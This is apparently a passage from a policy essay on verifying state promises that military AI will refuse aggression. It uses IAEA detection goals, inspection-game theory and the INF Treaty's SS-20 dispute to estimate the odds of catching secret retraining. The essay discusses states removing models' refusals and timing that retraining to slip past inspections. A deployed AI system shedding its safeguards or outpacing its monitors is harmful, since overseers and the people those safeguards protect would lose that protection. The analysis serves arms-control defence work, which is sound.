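The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar timing problem for decades. It inspects civilian nuclear sites, such as power stations and laboratories, to check that states do not divert plutonium or uranium to make bombs. The agency's threshold is the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The glossary also estimates the "conversion time", which is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

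The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
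| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The goals applied to states where the agency had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could take longer elsewhere. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, noted that agency guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, but that the annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors met them.

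Under the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, yet the detection goal for plutonium metal is three to four times the estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called this puzzling. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) considered the estimate reasonable. He calculated that in July 1945 Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

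Cochran also argued that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. Ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to write a report and for its governing board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Inspectors sometimes visited less often than the goals required, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted.

A state that knew the inspection schedule could take plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit and finish its weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. Unannounced visits would help only a little. If they came at random and averaged one a month, the chance of a visit during any ten days would be 1 − exp(−10/30), or about 28 per cent.

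Inspectors have tolerated this gap partly because the conversion times are based on pessimistic assumptions. The times are calculated as if the state had already built and tested its conversion plant and the other parts of the bomb, and they exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. A state that has not made those preparations needs longer, and inspectors or intelligence agencies may notice it making them. Since the 1990s the agency has increasingly looked at a country's whole nuclear programme as well as at individual sites. The 2022 glossary accordingly describes detection time as the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon.

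Seals and cameras also help inspectors tell whether anyone has touched the material since their last visit. The agency relies on deterrence too. The glossary says the risk of early detection should discourage a state, but calls the size of this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

AI inspectors would have fewer of these advantages. A state that copies a model still has the original, so there is no shortage like the one that diverted plutonium leaves in a state's accounts. Nuclear inspectors at least have a total to check, although measurement error can hide losses. Cochran estimated that a small plant extracting plutonium from used fuel could lose up to a significant quantity a year within its measurement error, and that a plant ten times larger could lose as much in about a month. A nuclear violator may also need years to build the plants that conversion requires, while a country with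 advanced AI already has the chips and engineers for retraining.

False alarms would also be harder to tolerate. When the IAEA checks nuclear accounts, it usually accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. At 5 per cent, a daily test of AI records would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and each might lead to an urgent challenge or an automatic penalty. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but gathering it would take longer.

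The nuclear example suggests slowing the violation as well as speeding up detection. A state that has only low-enriched uranium is months from a weapon, so inspectors can work at a reasonable pace. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose that verification and enforcement of AI treaties should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. If engineers could do the same for retraining, a ten-hour job would take about six weeks. Testing and installation would add another week. If discovery takes 60 days on average, the chance of discovering the violation before this work is finished would rise from 15 to about 56 per cent, not counting the time needed to respond. Harack and colleagues discuss models that resist retraining, which attempt something like this but are still experimental.

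### When fielding gives the rival time

Retraining speed may matter less than these calculations suggest. Defenders of AI commitments can argue that fielding a retrained model is slow and visible, that the rival can retrain its own models just as quickly, and that other intelligence would warn of an attack. The table gives a judgement of which arguments work in each of the five cases described earlier.

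| System | Fielding is slow enough to help | Rival can answer by retraining | Ordinary warning of attack would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model | Yes, while it stays in the laboratory | No answer needed yet | Yes |
| Staff planning assistant | Yes for now, less as updates speed up | Mostly | Yes |
| Group of cyber agents | No | Not if the first attack hits vital systems | Little |
| Drone force | Only if each drone needs its own update | Partly | Yes, unless the drones are already in position |
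| System advising on nuclear use | No | No | A little |

Slow installation could give the rival a much better chance of discovering a retrained model in time. Suppose the rival would need 600 days on average to find out while a few engineers are retraining the model, but only 20 days while the army is installing it across its headquarters. Three days of retraining followed by 30 days of installation would give the rival a 78 per cent chance of finding out, nearly all of it from the installation stage. If installation took three days, the chance would be 14 per cent.

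This is a good reply for the planning assistant, which matters militarily only when many headquarters depend on it. Many officers would have to use the altered version, and some might talk. But the reply will weaken if the Pentagon meets its target, or if all the headquarters connect to one central system. Changing the model on that system would change it for everyone at once, and most officers might not notice until they gave it an order the old version would have refused.

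A drone force falls in between. Loading new software onto thousands of aircraft by hand would take time and many people, but if the refusal is in the software that assigns missions, engineers may need to change only a few servers. Cyber agents and a system that advises on nuclear use need almost no fielding, since one altered copy could be enough.

### When the rival can retrain its own models

A rival that has trained the same refusal into its own models can remove it just as quickly, which gives it some protection if the other side cheats. Countries had less of this protection under missile treaties, because a country that had destroyed its missiles could need years to replace them.

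If both sides can retrain at the same speed, the violator still has a lead equal to the time the rival takes to detect the violation. Suppose that both sides need ten days to make a retrained model usable, and that the rival discovers the violation after 60 days. The violator is ready on day 10 and the rival on day 70, so the violator has a lead of 60 days.

A two-month lead would matter little if the altered model only helped staff officers write plans faster in peacetime. The rival might not even need to retrain its models to defend itself, since an anti-aggression commitment allows AI to help a country under attack. Its restrained models could plan a counterattack as soon as the war began, provided they had enough information to recognise who had started it. The argument therefore works fairly well for planning assistants, but it works for drones only if the rival has a comparable force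 of its own.

Detection comes too late when the first use of the altered system does the damage. If cyber agents have already shut down a country's radars, making its own models willing to attack doesn't help it. Retraining also can't undo a nuclear strike that an altered system encouraged. Daley makes a related point that states will value early warning of each other's training runs only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

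The rival's response time also depends on what it gave up because it trusted the commitment. If it only trained the same refusal into its models, it could reverse that in days. Bringing units back to full readiness might take weeks or months, and restarting a cancelled weapons programme could take years. So a state would be wiser to answer another state's AI commitment with one of its own than to give up ships or missiles in return.

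The ability to respond quickly can also create danger. In a crisis, a false alarm might lead one government to remove its restraints. The other might detect this, take it for preparation to attack, and do the same. Both commitments could collapse within a week even though neither side had planned to break its word. Pausing briefly to check the evidence would reduce this risk but use up some of the few days available.

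### A breach on the eve of war

A state could keep its promise for years and retrain its models only once it had decided to attack. No inspection system could reliably catch a change made in the last few days before the attack, but the rival might not need to detect it. An invasion also requires troops, fuel, ammunition and field hospitals near the border, and satellites and intercepted messages can reveal these preparations. American officials publicly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine weeks before it began in February 2022.

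Warning of this kind can also fail. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering but thought war unlikely until it was almost too late. A promise that AI would refuse to help with aggression could make such mistakes more likely if analysts treated it as evidence that a build-up was only an exercise.

For planning assistants and most drone forces, ordinary warning is still a strong answer to fast retraining, because an army has to move before it can carry out what the AI has planned. Relying on warning is expensive, though, because the rival can save money only by cutting forces that it could restore within the warning time.

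Cyber agents can attack without troops moving. They may have to explore the target's networks first, but states do this to each other in peacetime, so it doesn't show that an attack is near. A system that advises on nuclear use would become dangerous in a crisis that both sides could already see, and no satellite would show that its advice had changed. A country whose radars or nuclear command could fail in the first hour of a cyber attack needs protection that works without warning.

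## How much undetected cheating a state could accept

A state that cannot count on discovering a violation in time may still be safe if its rival decides that cheating isn't worth the risk. Ticket inspectors on public transport rely on the same idea when they check only some passengers but fine those without a ticket much more than the fare. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that fare-dodging costs more on average than buying a ticket once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine, and notes that Munich's figures are close to this threshold. If the fine were 30 times the fare, checking slightly more than one passenger in 30 would be enough.

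### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that a state is thinking of secretly retraining its models to accept aggressive orders. Let *p* be the chance that its rival finds out in time to respond. Let *G* be what the state gains, compared with keeping its promise, if the rival does not find out, and *L* what it loses if the rival does. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

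*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Dividing both sides by *pG* shows that the loss must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain. With the 15 per cent chance of discovery in the ten-day example, the loss must be more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times the gain.

| Chance of timely detection | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 32% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

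The value of *p* should be set for the method of cheating that is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator would choose that method, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of catching an altered model on declared computers but a 15 per cent chance of catching one on hidden chips, it should plan on 15 per cent.

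Whether a penalty could be 5.7 times the gain depends on what the state hopes to win. If the altered model only saves staff officers some work in peacetime, losing access to foreign chips or markets could easily be a large enough penalty. Trade sanctions would probably not deter a government that expects its cyber agents to win it a war. It would already expect sanctions for starting the war, so the penalty for breaking the AI promise would be only whatever its rivals added on top of those.

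A military strike might be a large enough penalty, but few governments would believe that a nuclear power would attack them over a mismatch in computing records. Actual penalties have been much milder. The Congressional Research Service describes the American response to Russia's 9M729 missile as a mix of diplomatic, military and economic measures. Russia kept the missile, and the United States then withdrew from the treaty, which freed Russia from the ban it had been breaking.

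Losing the agreement itself is a more credible penalty, provided both sides value it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of more powerful AI. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully, but loses 1.5 if the other side discovers the cheating in time and the race resumes. The condition above then requires a detection chance of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent. The threat is credible because the injured country does better by resuming the race (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

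Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and a pause offers benefits that an anti-aggression commitment may not. In his example, the countries gain from cooperating mostly because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and otherwise because they save money on development. Two states that promised only not to use AI for aggression would go on developing it, so they would have less to lose if the agreement collapsed. With a 15 per cent chance of detection, even Gan's loss of 1.5 would deter only states that would gain less than about 0.26 from cheating.

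Monitoring that is enough to deter a violation would not reliably stop one. At Gan's threshold of 32 per cent, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. By his formula, cutting that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. A rival that relies on deterrence therefore depends on the other government having made roughly the same calculation and reached the same answer.

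Reducing the gain from cheating can deter a state, just as increasing the penalty can. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging AI agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning an AI race. If the gain fell by nine-tenths, a 15 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating with a penalty of about 0.6 times the original gain.

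### Announcing inspections in advance

The condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose when to look, and a violator can adapt. Mathematicians model this contest as an inspection game. Dresher's RAND paper *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

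The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection, and the inspected state can see whether the inspector has used it. Suppose the state would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives formulas for a more general game, which imply that the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise wait for the second. Inspecting early is risky because it leaves the state free to cheat in the second period. Even against this strategy, the state can gain, on average, a third of what a successful violation would bring.

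With a fixed quota of inspections, a patient violator can therefore tell when it is safe to cheat. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to choose their timing. For AI, the two governments could draw a random sample of recorded jobs every day, with no yearly limit to use up.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler asked what would change if the inspector announced its random strategy and could not depart from it. Without such a commitment, if the state always complied, the inspector would save its inspections for later, and the state could then safely cheat. Both sides therefore have to act unpredictably, and the state cheats some of the time. If the inspector instead commits to inspecting when a roulette wheel that both sides can check tells it to, it cannot hold back inspections because it expects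 compliance, and the state does best to comply as long as an inspection remains.

Von Stengel's formulas show how much this can help. In the two-period game, suppose the inspector considers a violation it catches half as bad as one it misses. Commitment then lowers the probability that the state cheats in the first period from two-thirds to zero. The inspector's expected loss falls by half, even though it inspects just as often as before. The improvement comes entirely from the inspector being bound, so a government that might quietly skip inspections before a summit would lose that benefit.

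Deterrence gets harder when inspections also produce false alarms. Avenhaus points out that an honest state then faces losses too, which makes compliance less attractive. If innocent and guilty states suffer the same penalty, the chance of detection is 15 per cent and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, the penalty must be 8.5 times the gain from cheating, compared with 5.7 times without false alarms. If false alarms were as likely as detections, no penalty would deter cheating, because an honest state would be punished as often as a guilty one.

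In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can solve this by always inspecting and announcing in advance how sensitive its test will be, including how many false alarms it will accept. If the inspector chooses the sensitivity well, the inspected state does at least as well by complying as by cheating. For AI, governments could agree beforehand which kinds of mismatch would lead to a question and which to an inspection or a penalty.

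### What an alarm would mean

Even a good test can raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of cheating in a given period, and its rival's test detects 90 per cent of violations but raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no violation. Nearly three-quarters of the test's alarms would then be false. A detection rate of 90 per cent is ambitious. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that the international body that monitors nuclear tests aims for at least that rate with 1-kiloton explosions.

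In 1,000 such periods, the state would cheat in 20, and the test would catch 18 of those violations. It would also raise false alarms in 49 of the 980 honest periods. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would correspond to actual violations. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the test and with what the rival believed beforehand.

| Chance of cheating before the test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
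|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 79% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Analysts who start with different views of the other government can therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm. If one puts the chance of cheating at 2 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, the first will conclude that the alarm is probably false and the second that it is probably real, though both have calculated correctly.

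A second alarm from an independent test would raise the 27 per cent to about 87 per cent. But a second test takes time, and its alarm adds little evidence if the same software fault caused both.

Acting on an alarm that is 27 per cent likely to be right makes sense only if ignoring a real violation would do at least 2.7 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. A government can easily justify a small step, such as asking for an explanation or disconnecting a vulnerable network, because it does little harm if the alarm is false. Putting nuclear forces on alert or removing the restraints from its own models is much harder to justify, because an innocent rival might respond in kind. But ignoring the alarm could be just as serious if the altered models were about to disable the radars that warn of a nuclear strike.

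Milburn and Watman recommended graded responses to suspected cheating in their paper for the Mershon Center. They thought the United States did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt to act on a suspicion. It could ask the Soviets to clear up the ambiguity, warn them that it was watching, demand that they correct the problem or show that there was none, or threaten to drop its own restraint in the same area. They also treated the Soviet reply as evidence, since a state that answers openly is less likely to be hiding something.

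An inspection might not resolve a suspicion of cheating. Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, asked in January 1988 what would happen if inspectors investigated a suspicion and found nothing. The US government might be reassured, or it might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Halsted expected inspections to inspire the most confidence when Americans already believed that the Soviets were complying. The same doubt would arise if inspectors found the approved model running on a suspect computer, since the owner could have put it back before they arrived.

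### The dispute over hidden SS-20s

In 1988 the Senate had to vote on the INF Treaty while American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets had. The table uses figures from the newspaper clipping in the CIA file. The last two columns show how many missiles each estimate implied the Soviets were hiding and how many warheads those missiles could carry at three each.

| Source | SS-20 missiles | Implied hidden missiles | Warheads they could carry |
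|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet declaration | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| CIA and State Department | 700 | 50 | 150 |
| Majority view in a draft joint estimate | 950 | 300 | 900 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 | 1,050–1,650 |

The lower estimates had already proved wrong once. In 1987 the CIA and the State Department's analysts put the total at 550 to 600, and were embarrassed when the Soviets declared more. The higher estimates relied partly on an assumption about how many spare missiles the Soviets kept for each launcher. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reports that Senator Helms called the Soviet figure "absurdly low" and brought a top-secret document to the opening hearing. He said the CIA's director had called the document's allegations "substantially accurate". A Democratic senator replied that the director had also written that they were not enough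 to draw conclusions about Soviet behaviour.

Shultz told the senators that no treaty could fully guarantee compliance, and promised to "react vigorously" to signs of a violation. In May the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012).

Senators could accept the uncertainty partly because of Nitze's point about testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles* reports that General Larry Welch, the head of the Air Force, backed this point by calling untested missiles "useless". The treaty also made it harder to hide SS-20s among the similar SS-25s. Six times a year, the United States could have the Soviets open the garages at an SS-25 base so that satellites could see inside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons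 their warheads gave off.

The Soviets also had little to gain from cheating. Halsted argued that they had no reason to hide SS-20s because they could openly build SS-25s able to hit the same targets, and each side had more than 10,000 strategic nuclear weapons outside the treaty. By the condition above, when the gain from cheating is close to zero, a small penalty is enough to deter it, even if detection is unlikely.

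If the Soviets cheated anyway, NATO would still have other forces. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) listed the American nuclear weapons remaining in Europe, the British and French nuclear forces, and conventional forces, including more than 300,000 American troops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the treaty "militarily sufficient and also adequately verifiable".

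Rejecting the treaty would not have removed the hidden missiles either. Even if the Soviets had 1,200 SS-20s, the top of the Defense Intelligence Agency's range in the table, the treaty would cut that force to 550, and without it all 1,200 would remain. In return, the United States had to destroy 859 missiles. Senate staff estimated that the treaty would remove nearly four times as many Soviet warheads as American ones from front-line service.

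### Making the risk acceptable for AI

An altered AI model does not decay in storage as a missile does, and its owner can test it in secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that most experts would accept as conclusive. A state relying on an anti-aggression commitment would therefore have to depend more on the other conditions that made the INF risk tolerable.

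Forces that can survive a surprise attack matter most, as they did in the debate over New START. Gan's model suggests why. If two countries are equally capable and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter a secret advance, because the cheating country is ahead as soon as it starts. In his example, cooperation is possible only if a cheating country would need a lead of about seven months to win. A short lead is much less useful against a country whose submarines can still retaliate and whose commanders can reach them without the main networks.

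A state can also limit what an altered system could reach. It could ask its rival to keep AI models away from weapons and nuclear command, but that would be another promise to verify. It has more control over its own systems, and can keep its radars and command links off networks that foreign agents could enter, maintain a second set of links that work differently, and let officers run essential systems by hand. These measures reduce the rival's gain from cheating whether or not anyone detects the cheating.

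A late discovery would do less harm to a state that could quickly restore its own options. In Gan's main example, the two countries can keep cooperating for 18.9 months if each can respond immediately to a violation, but for only 10.9 months if responding takes two months. The period is limited because computing power grows during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. A state that had trained its own models to refuse aggression could keep an earlier version ready for use. Its rival might reasonably see that as preparation to break the promise, so the two sides might put such copies under seals that would show if either had opened one.

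Finally, a state should compare the agreement with having none, and not with perfect compliance. Consider only the extra damage that AI could add to a rival's attack. Without an agreement, the rival's AI is free to help. With one, it helps only if the rival cheats and escapes timely detection. If the chance of cheating is 20 per cent and the chance of detection 15 per cent, this happens with a probability of

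0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17.

By this measure, the state is better off with the agreement unless the defences it gave up would have limited the damage to about a sixth of what it now faces.

That calculation is too generous if 20 per cent is the chance that the rival cheats in an ordinary year. The government that matters here is one that has decided to attack, and it is much more likely to cheat than one that hasn't. If its chance of cheating is 90 per cent, its AI will help in about 77 per cent of cases, and a rise of about 30 per cent in the damage cancels the agreement's benefit. The calculation leaves out the money that the agreement saves and the possibility that it dissuades an undecided government from attacking. Even so, a state should be wary of giving up much for a promise that its rival would break just when it was needed.

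Monitoring can also cost more than the agreement is worth. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, each country's payoff after paying for monitoring is 1.64, compared with 1.0 in an open race. By month 24, growth in computing power has made the necessary monitoring so expensive that the payoff would be only 0.70. Both countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

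### Whether relying on the promise would weaken the protections

Critics of the INF Treaty argued that agreements weaken the defences that make cheating tolerable. General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe for eight years, argued this in an article reprinted in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a briefing file for a Senate hearing. He thought NATO needed its new American missiles even if the Soviets had no SS-20s, because the American missiles could reliably hit targets deep inside the Soviet Union. Without them, the only NATO aircraft with any chance of reaching those targets would be the F-111s based in England. In his view, the treaty would eliminate one of the forces NATO would need if the Soviets cheated or attacked.

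An opinion article in the other CIA file made an early version of DeSutter's and Weldon's warnings about complacency, complaining that the treaty seemed to offer security "cheaply and easily". Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, disagreed about the treaty's military effect and told the Senate that he could still carry out his mission. The Soviet Union broke up four years after the treaty was signed, so neither view was really tested.

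The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. Backup links, manual controls and officers who can plan without AI all cost money, and most of the time they seem unnecessary. Each year that inspectors report no violations, a finance ministry will find it easier to argue for cutting them. But a clean report is little evidence of compliance if the test is weak. If the chance of cheating is 2 per cent and the test would catch only 15 per cent of violations, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 1.7 per cent. With a 90 per cent detection rate, it would lower it to about 0.2 per cent.

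Supporters of such a commitment can reply that governments choose whether to make these cuts. A legislature could fund the protections separately for several years, so that a good inspection report would not automatically put them at risk. It could also require the armed forces to hold an annual exercise that assumes the rival has cheated undetected. It could then refuse to cut any system that the exercise showed they needed.
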